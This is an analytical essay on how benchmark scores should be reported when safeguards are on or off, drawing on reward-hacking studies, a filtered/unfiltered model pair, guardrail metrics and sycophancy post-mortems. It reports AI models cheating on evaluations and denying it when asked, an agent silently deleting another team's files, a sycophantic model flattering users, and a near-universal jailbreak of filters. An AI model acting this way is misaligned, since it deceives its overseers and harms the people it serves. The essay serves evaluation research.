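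When cheating is rare, most flags are false. Only 2 of the 120 passes with the safeguard are exploited, so the same detector would flag about six honest runs and fewer than two exploits. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported a very high false-positive rate for both of its detection methods, one of which was to inspect runs with suspiciously high scores. METR now has several people check each flagged run before changing its score. This removes false alarms but can't find exploits that nobody flagged. When METR read every run in three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed and so didn't produce high scores.

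The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts as lower bounds for this reason. Its researchers adjusted a monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that the models, when asked, did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

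The Decoder reports that AISI's monitor flagged between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. Dreadnode found cheating attempts in 56.5% of GPT-5.4's runs without an instruction, 30.4% with the standard one and 8.7% with the severe one. AISI's tasks came with rules about what was allowed, so its GPT-5.4 figure is best compared with the last two. The difference in instructions may explain more of the gap between AISI's and Dreadnode's figures than any difference between their detectors.

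Detectors may also miss more cheating in the runs that matter most to a time horizon. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge and found that it missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a search for the flag file at step 200. They added a program that searches for commands that suggest cheating, had the judge reconsider any disagreement, and sent unresolved cases to a person. The program can wrongly flag legitimate attacks, because it flags any command that reads a flag file, even one the agent has sent to the vulnerable program as part of such an attack. The researchers did not measure the error rate of the judge or of the whole procedure, so the 26.1% solve rate has an unknown amount of error in addition to sampling error.

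In METR's tests, five long tasks with six runs each would give only 30 runs. On the simplified curve above, three missed exploits among them would raise the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and the time horizon from 16 hours to about 30 hours.

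## Safeguards on released models: one model scored with and without its filters

A company can release a model with filters that stop people from using it to do harm. These safeguards target misuse by users rather than shortcuts by the model, so a higher score without them need not involve cheating. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 has extra filters, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5 runs without some of those filters and went only to vetted partners, beginning with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software.

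The versions with and without filters form a natural ablation, though it does not remove every safeguard. Mythos 5 still refuses some requests because of its training, and Anthropic used another version with that training removed for its weapons tests.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists the topics that trigger the new filters: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (copying a model's abilities into a competing one). The filters are classifiers, and the one for cybersecurity works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

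What happens next depends on how the user reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. This is called a fallback. In the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model, the default is a refusal that states the category of the problem. Developers can send the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback. Some other Anthropic interfaces always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session.

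The filters can also trigger partway through a task. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the filters flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If fallback is on, one model can therefore start a long task and another continue it.

Anthropic revised the card two days after launch because it had replaced the filter for frontier AI development. The original filter altered the model's capabilities while it ran. The new one passes the request to an Opus model, as the other filters do. This makes scoring easier because evaluators can count refusals and fallbacks, whereas an answer from a model weakened by a filter looks like any other answer.

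### Which version Anthropic tests

The card's rule is to test Mythos 5 where the underlying capability matters and Fable 5 where ordinary users' experience matters, and to note which model was used each time. This leaves few direct comparisons. Of the 26 rows in the card's summary of capabilities, four have scores for both models, 15 only for Mythos 5, and seven only for Fable 5. An outside organization ran the test in at least six of the seven Fable-only rows, so the choice of model seems to have depended partly on who was testing.

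A fifth pair appears later in the card, for Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks. These are all five, with Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | **80.3%** | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | **95.5%** | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | **85.0%** | **85.0%** | 83.4% |
| Toolathlon | **61.7%** | **61.7%** | 59.9% |
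| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | **88.0%** | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Four of the five gaps are half a point or less, which is well within the range expected from chance. On Toolathlon, for example, Fable 5 solved 74 of the 108 tasks in at least one of three trials and 60 in all three, compared with 72 and 63 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's launch post compares both versions with rival models in a single table and calls Fable 5 state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks tested. But the summary in the card gives no Fable 5 scores for Humanity's Last Exam (a broad test of expert knowledge), either part of the biology test BioMysteryBench, or the physics test CritPt. Those rows contain Mythos 5's scores, and Fable 5's filters intervene most in science. The post explains that flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. It adds that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions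 Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. But benchmarks contain far more hard science and security work than ordinary sessions do, so the 95% figure is little help in interpreting a benchmark score.

The labels need checking too. When Anthropic revised the card, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" in the figures for three benchmarks. The result on OfficeQA, a test of questions about US Treasury documents, is still labeled Mythos 5, although Anthropic ran it in the production configuration with the classifiers on. A product name is evidently not enough to identify a row, so readers also need to know which filters were running and what happened when one triggered.

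### How much a fallback costs

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the one pair with a gap worth explaining. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the other trials went as well as they would have for Mythos 5, the whole loss comes from the flagged ones. Let r be the flagged share, m the unfiltered model's pass rate on flagged tasks, and b the pass rate on those tasks after fallback. Then

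loss from the filters = r(m − b).

For a loss of 3.7 points and r = 0.209, the difference m − b is about 18 points. Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points across all the tasks. The difference could be larger here because the filters caught the tasks where Mythos 5 has its largest advantage, because changing models partway lowered the score, or by chance. With 445 trials for each version, treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 3.7-point loss runs from about −1 to +8.

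The formula also shows why frequent intervention may barely lower the score. If Opus 4.8 does as well as Mythos 5 on the flagged tasks, m − b is zero, so the loss is zero whatever the value of r. On ExploitBench, by contrast, the filters flagged 99% of attempts and the two models differ widely. Each attempt can earn up to 16 points for successive stages of an attack. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 in the setting where the harness prompted it to continue, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

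Gaming the tests probably doesn't explain that difference. ExploitBench's grader reruns each attack with the program's memory rearranged at random, so an agent can't pass by hard-coding a memory address it happened to find. In the coding tests, both versions may have copied published fixes, as Cursor found Opus 4.8 doing, but the filters don't target copying, so they give no reason to expect Mythos 5 to copy more. Mythos 5 is therefore not a degenerate variant, and its extra points appear to reflect extra work.

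The remaining difference is a mixture of overblocking and a real cost of safety, two of the explanations given earlier for a higher score. ExploitBench shows the latter, since Anthropic wants to withhold the ability to build attacks from the public. FigQA, which asks about figures in biology papers, shows overblocking. Mythos 5 scored 88.9% on it without tools. Fable 5 scored lower, though Anthropic does not give the score, and Anthropic attributes the drop to filters that react to biological images rather than to poorer vision. Anthropic also concedes in the launch post that it made the filters stricter than ideal to release the model sooner.

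### When every task falls back

In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Attackers also reconstruct software from compiled files, and the cybersecurity filter blocks such work. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Fable 5's fallback rate on this benchmark as 100%.

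None of the three rules for counting exploited runs gives a useful score for Fable 5 when applied to flagged tasks. If flagged tasks count as failures, the score is zero. If the evaluator drops them, no tasks remain. If the fallback answers count on their merits, the result is essentially a score for Opus 4.8, with perhaps some early work by Fable 5. Anthropic reported no ProgramBench result for Fable 5 in June, saying that the filters had blocked the tasks. It reported scores of 84–93% for the unfiltered model and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, each over one to five episodes of work.

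Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, appeared in September and gives Fable 5 a score of 86.3% on ProgramBench, compared with 87.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had changed the grading to count only tests that the original program passes, so the figure is not comparable with June's ranges. The description of the test also doesn't give a fallback rate. The 86.3% is largely Opus 4.8's score if the filters still caught every task, but it may be Fable 5's own if Anthropic had narrowed or switched off the filters by then. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about what the product can do, and the fallback rate would show which is right.

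### How outside evaluators scored Fable 5

Most outside evaluators had no access to Mythos 5 and had to decide how to handle the flagged tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before its release, enabled fallback to Opus 4.8 and graded the responses from either model. Opus 4.8 was used for about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's ten-part Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5.

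Fable 5 would probably still lead Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without the correct answers that Opus 4.8 contributed to its blended score. Artificial Analysis reports enough figures to check this. Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks. Counting those tasks as failures would erase the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than three-quarters of them correctly, and it gets fewer than half of the questions right overall.

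Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company also ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.

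The 55.56% score is a poor measure of what the model knows about science. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, so the filters appear to lower the score by about a point when Opus 4.8 answers the flagged ones. The 37.6-point drop is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable 5's place, so at least that share must have been flagged. But the 55.56% does reflect the API's default behavior, which is to refuse flagged questions without giving an answer. Developers who never switched on fallback would get about that share of correct answers. The 93.18% score applies to developers who did switch it on and to people who use the apps.

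The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which records a switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so an evaluator who reads only the answers would miss it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates:

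| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | **23.8%** | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| All | 22.0% | **24.0%** | not given |

The top row is the fairest comparison of the models themselves, provided the rivals' scores come from the same tasks. In that row, Fable 5 scores seven points above Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5. The diverted tasks could be harder for any model, so the 17.6% doesn't by itself show how much the fallback lowered the score. The reported refusal rate also doesn't match the scores. If Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, as the article says, the combined rate would be 21.0%, but the reported 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. Perhaps the evaluators counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, or weighted the tasks.

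The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because of another safeguard. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days to detect attacks, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. As a result, the public had no verified score in June, though the September card lists ARC-AGI results for the model.

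Anthropic measured Fable 5's capabilities by testing Mythos 5, and its card also reports tests of Mythos 5 by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the safety measures made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. However, evaluators without special access had no way to check the figures.

### The same name with a stricter filter

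Anthropic suspended both models shortly after the launch and later restored them. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to government directives. The restored Fable 5 had a new cybersecurity classifier, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares it with the June release on the company's own benchmarks.

On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the restored model scored 54.8%, about ten points less than in June. Almost all of the drop came from the half of the test in which the agent diagnoses faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves connecting software components, it fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, was nearly unchanged, at 43.3% compared with 43.6% in June.

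The filter explains the restored model's results better than the weakness at diagnosis that Mercor suggests, because Mercor also reports that the new classifier flags more harmless debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. If the two halves count equally, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points in June and by 9.5 after its return, so the stricter filter removed more than half of that lead. A buyer who relied on June's score would have received a noticeably weaker product under the same name. Mercor does not give the fallback rates from before and after the change, which would have settled the cause.

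### Fable 5.1 under different counting rules

By September, Anthropic had made the filters more precise. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the release of Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the cybersecurity filters now block 60% fewer harmless requests. Filter interventions still affect the scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and reports each affected score in two ways. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The score is 85.02% if those tasks are counted normally and 79.03% if they are all counted as failures.

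These figures are enough to work out how the assisted tasks went. The two scores correspond to 227 and 211 passes, so 16 of the 23 assisted tasks passed. The same calculation works for SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and it also gives the score that Vals would have reported if it had dropped those tasks:

| Assisted tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
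| Count as failures | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 10.7% (28 of 262) |
| Dropped | **86.5%** (211 of 244) | **41.8%** (28 of 67) |
| Graded as they stand | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 22.9% (60 of 262) |

Dropping the runs with exploited passes always gave a score between the other two. Dropping the assisted tasks gives the highest score here, because they passed less often than the unassisted ones (70% compared with 86% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 16% compared with 42% on SRE Bench). A company that wanted to flatter its model could therefore nearly double its SRE Bench score by leaving out the assisted tasks and explaining that another model had interfered with them. These numbers don't show whether the unfiltered model would have done better on those tasks or whether the tasks are simply hard.

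Anthropic's own comparison for this release uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That is a little too confident, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.3 to 2.8 points. A gap of 5.1 points is therefore at the edge of what chance could produce, though comparing the scores task by task might narrow the uncertainty.

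A footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The benchmark covers computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and work on graphics processors. paddo points out that none of this is cybersecurity, which makes overblocking the most likely explanation. But if Anthropic took the measurement before it improved these "earlier" filters, customers may have received a better product than the 55.8% suggests. Running the benchmark again with the new filters would show how much of the gap they closed.

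paddo also writes that Anthropic had now put both versions in one benchmark table for the first time. The June card had already done so, and a note under its table gave fallback as the reason for the lower scores. By this measure the September summary is less informative. It combines the two names in one column, and only the Terminal-Bench row has a separate figure for each.

The scoring rule also varies. paddo quotes the September card as saying that on OSWorld and AutomationBench, two tests of computer and business tasks, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero wherever the filters intervened. Those scores correspond to the API's default. A reader who compares them with another evaluator's blended score will conclude that the model is worse at such work, when part of the difference comes from how refusals were handled.

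### When the fallback model is easier to attack

The filtered version of Fable 5.1 did not always score better on safety tests than the unfiltered one. Anthropic ran its attack tests with the production filters on, and paddo reports how fallback models affected the results. In one test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a coding agent, the filters diverted 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack was against a fallback model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself. In a test of agents that operate a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

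Selection explains part of this difference. The filters divert the requests that look most dangerous, so Fable 5.1 was left with easier ones, and its perfect record on those doesn't show that it would have resisted the rest. Anthropic also reports a difference that selection doesn't explain. In its alignment tests, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A table with only that measurement would show safety improving when a safeguard is removed.

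The filters may still be worth having because they keep the strongest model's knowledge of hacking and biology away from people who would misuse it. Help from a weaker model is less dangerous, even if that model is easier to persuade. Anthropic could also send flagged requests to a fallback model that resists attacks better, or refuse more of them outright.

### Risk assessors and buyers

The unfiltered score is the one to report when assessing risk, because the filters do not change what the weights can do and people may get past them. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that, during brief testing, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the filters generally. Anthropic also warns in its card that a well-resourced state might have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered model's biological capabilities, for example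 by stealing the weights. A table that gave only Fable 5's result on ExploitBench would suggest that Anthropic held nothing more dangerous than Opus 4.8, when it held a model that scored nearly twice as high. Regulators also need the unfiltered score, whether or not the law requires companies to disclose it.

The unfiltered score is also steadier. Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time, as the ten-point change on APEX-SWE shows, so a series of filtered scores reflects changes in the filters as well as progress in the model. Researchers tracking AI capabilities with filtered scores would have recorded a decline between June and the re-release.

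Buyers need the score with the filters on. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and a customer whose requests often triggered the filters would mostly have received output from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's score is irrelevant to that customer, even if Anthropic measured it accurately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes this case in asking evaluators to report what a developer can count on in practice as well as the model's best performance.

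The performance a developer can count on depends on whether fallback is used and on the field of work. The delivered performance of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond was about 93% with fallback and 56% without. An average over many subjects is little help, because the filters hardly affect a law firm but constantly affect a biology laboratory. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on its Legal Research Bench, but on SRE Bench one is more than twice the other. A useful report for buyers would give the fallback rate and both scores for each field, with the test date and filter version.

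Some buyers can now switch from the filtered model to the unfiltered one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November, which share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology filters on the version open to everybody. Organizations doing beneficial work in those two fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs that Anthropic has recently expanded. A biomedical company that qualifies can use the model that earned the unfiltered score in its field, while a company that is turned down has to plan with the filtered score.

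## Guardrail metrics: measuring what the headline leaves out

Reporting a second number beside the headline score makes no difference unless somebody has to act on it. Companies that test changes to websites and apps faced this problem before AI laboratories did. They solved it with guardrail metrics, which can block a change no matter how much it improves the headline score.

### Rules from online experiments

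In an A/B test, a company gives one random group of users the old version of a product and another group the new one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ordinary results were so bad that people clicked on more advertisements. The bug was in effect an ablation of Bing's ranking system, and it raised two of the company's main metrics.

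Kohavi and colleagues recommended counting sessions per user instead, since people return to a search engine that works. A 2020 textbook with the same main title, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, adds two kinds of guardrails. Some, such as limits on loading time, protect the business, and others check the experiment, for example by confirming that the two groups have the intended sizes.

At the streaming company Spotify, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, turned such checks into a rule for deciding whether to release a change. The last column below applies their four types of metric to the removal of a safeguard:

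| Type | Condition for release | Spotify's example | In a safeguard ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has significantly improved | Music minutes played | Pass rate |
| Guardrail | All are shown to be within their margins | Podcast minutes played | Exploited share |
| Deterioration | None has significantly worsened | Share of users with a crash | Solve rate |
| Quality | No test finds a fault in the experiment | Group sizes | Same tasks, tools and time limits |

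Spotify releases a change only if it meets all four conditions. Success and guardrail metrics are also tested for deterioration, which matters in large experiments. Suppose that removing a safeguard raises the exploited share by half a point, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The rise is within a one-point margin but almost certainly real, so the third condition blocks the change.

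Each added guardrail is another chance to block a harmless change, though it doesn't make a wrong release more likely, because a bad change has to pass all of them. If ten independent guardrails each pass a harmless change 80% of the time, all ten pass it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To keep the overall figure at 80% with one success metric and three guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues would design each test to pass 95% of the time, which takes more data. A team with a fixed number of runs is better off with two or three guardrails that it can measure well.

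The main alternative to guardrail metrics is to combine all the metrics into one score. Schultzberg and colleagues object that designing such a score takes prolonged research and that the results are hard to interpret. For AI systems, a worse problem is that a gain in one part of the score can offset a loss in another, as happened in the biography task. A separate limit on false claims would have prevented that.

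### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often defend the removal of a safeguard by reporting that the bad behaviour did not significantly increase. A guardrail requires stronger evidence. Let δ be the true rise in the exploited share when the safeguard is removed, and m the largest rise the team would tolerate. The two tests begin from different assumptions:

ordinary significance test: assume δ = 0, and look for evidence that δ differs from 0

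non-inferiority test: assume δ ≥ m, and look for evidence that δ < m

In the first test, a lack of data favours the team that wants to remove the safeguard, whereas in the second it counts against that team.

Suppose a team runs an agent 500 times with a safeguard and 500 times without it. It finds 10 exploited runs with the safeguard (2%) and 15 without (3%), and it had set a margin of 2 points in advance. The observed rise is 1 point, with a standard error of

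√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.03 × 0.97/500) = 0.0099, or about 0.99 points.

The rise is about one standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.31, so the difference is not significant. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

1 + 1.645 × 0.99 ≈ 2.6 points.

Since 2.6 is more than 2, the version without the safeguard fails the guardrail. The data are compatible both with no change and with an exploited share that has more than doubled. An experiment of this size would miss a true doubling, from 2% to 4%, slightly more than half the time, so "no significant difference" does not show that removing the safeguard is safe.

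With only 100 runs of each version and the same percentages, the difference would be even further from significance, but the upper bound would rise to 4.6 points. A team that wanted to report no significant difference could do so by running fewer tests.

Failing the guardrail doesn't show that removing the safeguard is harmful, because the team may just need more runs. If removal has no effect and both rates are 2%, about 600 runs per version give an 80% chance of passing. If the true rise is 1 point, the team needs about 3,000 per version for the same chance. These figures treat all runs as independent. If the 500 runs are 100 tasks with five attempts each, attempts at the same task will tend to have the same outcome, and the correct upper bound is probably higher than 2.6 points.

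The result also depends on the margin, which can't be determined statistically. For a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, a margin of two points permits a doubling. A team that chooses the margin after seeing the data can pass almost anything. Repeated use can also lead to what clinical trial researchers call biocreep. If each release may be up to 2 points worse than the one before, ten releases can produce a total decline of 20 points without any of them failing. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline prevents this.

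### Return and cost in safe reinforcement learning

Robotics researchers have long had to report a safety measure beside performance, because a robot can reach its target quickly by driving through something it should avoid. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Safety Gym has since been superseded, but it still shows how tables that report both measures work. The return is the total reward for the task, and the cost is the number of time steps in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone. The experiments limited the cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode.

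Agents trained without the constraint earned the highest returns but also had the highest costs. Other agents were trained with a penalty whose weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Their costs came close to the limit, but their returns were much lower. Agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to respect the limit at every training step, earned more than the penalized agents but exceeded the limit. A ranking by return alone puts the unconstrained agents first and the penalized agents last.

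Ray and colleagues had a rule for columns that disagree. Any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above any agent that does not. Between two agents that both meet it, one ranks higher only if it is better on return or on the average cost during training, and no worse on the other. These invented figures show how that works:

| Agent | Return | Cost per episode after training | Average cost per 1,000 steps of training |
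|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | **20** | 60 | 55 |
| A | 17 | 31 | 36 |
| B | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| C | 12 | **22** | **28** |

B and C both rank above A and the unconstrained agent. Neither ranks above the other, because B has the higher return and C did less damage while learning. Under the rule, whoever will use the robot chooses between them, which seems right, since a crash during training matters much more for a physical machine than for a simulated one.

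The weakness is the sharp cost limit of 25. An agent with a cost of 26 loses to one with a cost of 24, whatever their returns, even if a repeat run would reverse their order. Requiring the upper confidence bound on the cost to be below 25 would at least stop an agent from qualifying by luck.

The unconstrained agents did reach their targets, so their extra return was mostly a real cost of safety, in the sense used earlier. A cost column is therefore useful even when nobody has cheated.

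### Credit for admitting ignorance

A language model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure has a safeguard against false statements, and on most benchmarks that safeguard lowers the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models that differ only in this respect. Model A says when it is uncertain, and model B guesses instead. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, B scores higher because its guesses are sometimes right.

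Two of OpenAI's models show how little of this appears in the accuracy column. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same research, gives their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The lower two rows follow from the other three:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | **24%** |
| Wrong | **26%** | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
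| Correct, as a share of questions answered | **46%** | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, with 1 point off for each error | **−4** | −51 |

The older o4-mini leads by 2 points in accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Its lead is smaller than the test's error rate, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts at about 3% of questions. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. The two models differ in much more than their tendency to abstain, so this is not a clean ablation like the comparison of A with B. But gpt-5-thinking-mini could have overtaken o4-mini by guessing on the 52% of questions it declined and getting one guess in 25 right.

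Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. With a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability c of being right expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A target of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 90% makes it 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the formula returns to ordinary accuracy, under which a guess with any chance of success beats an admission of ignorance.

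The table's last row uses the penalty for a 50% target, and both models score below zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them both. The comparison is partly unfair, because the test instructions didn't mention a penalty. But that program would also make no errors, simply because it attempts no answers, so a low error rate can't be the only goal.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that reports it could not fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair, while an agent that fools the tests gets full marks. Reporting failure is often an agent's only alternative to an exploit, so this scoring discourages the behaviour that a safeguard against reward hacking is meant to produce.

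Kalai and colleagues are sceptical of adding separate tests for hallucination, meaning plausible false statements. They point out that a single separate test is enough to stop a model from beginning too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests. Abstaining does lower those scores, so developers who compete on them will go on rewarding guesses. This is a good argument against an extra column that nobody has to act on. It is weaker against a guardrail that can block a release, because then a higher accuracy score can't compensate for the errors. A public ranking has no release to block, so the better remedy there is to change the score itself, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

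### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such guardrail for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. By OpenAI's account, this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update resembles an ablation in which a safeguard is weakened rather than removed. OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Testing the changes one at a time, as ablation tables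 usually do, would not have caught this combined effect.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and its post-mortem concedes that "this was the wrong call".

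The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users approved of its answers and then tested it partly on whether users liked it. A model that has learned to please people will do well on both measures, so the second was not an independent check on the first. Bing's revenue figures had the same defect, since they reflected what users did in the moment and did not measure whether the product had served them.

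OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over poor behaviour even when the A/B tests look good, and even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' opinions. In April, qualitative evidence could not block a launch. The post-mortem has no figures for the A/B tests or for sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't work out what margin would have stopped the release.

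### Measuring the propensity to cheat

A guardrail metric for reward hacking should measure how often a model cheats when it has the chance, not just whether it ever does. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the AI Security Institute's tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, so a yes-or-no column would have given them all the same entry.

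Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives 20 models a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 8.0% and 18.6%. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and didn't report it.

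As with the training runs described earlier, an average can hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of only 4%, but a company whose work resembles that scenario should avoid the model. Gray Swan publishes results by environment, so readers can check for such concentrations.

The intervals are also wide for a guardrail. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Suppose a company uses GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a rate of 0.8%, and would accept a replacement that cheats up to 5 points more often. The observed gap is only 3.3 points, but the upper end of the interval puts Opus as much as 7 points higher, even if Astra's rate is exactly right. Opus 5.5 therefore fails the guardrail, although the true gap may well be within the 5-point limit.

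Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. This is still better than having developers score their own models, but it is a reason to want a second tracker run by somebody else.

Other benchmarks differ mainly in how they establish that an agent cheated. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) log file access and code changes in machine learning tasks, and count two offences separately: altering the score calculation and reading the held-out test data during training. Counting them separately helps a team choose a remedy, since locking the grader does not protect the test data. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ran 13 models on tool-using tasks, alone and in chains, using chain length as a proxy for longer assignments. A safeguard that looks unnecessary on single tasks could matter more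 on a long chain, where an agent has more chances to take a shortcut.

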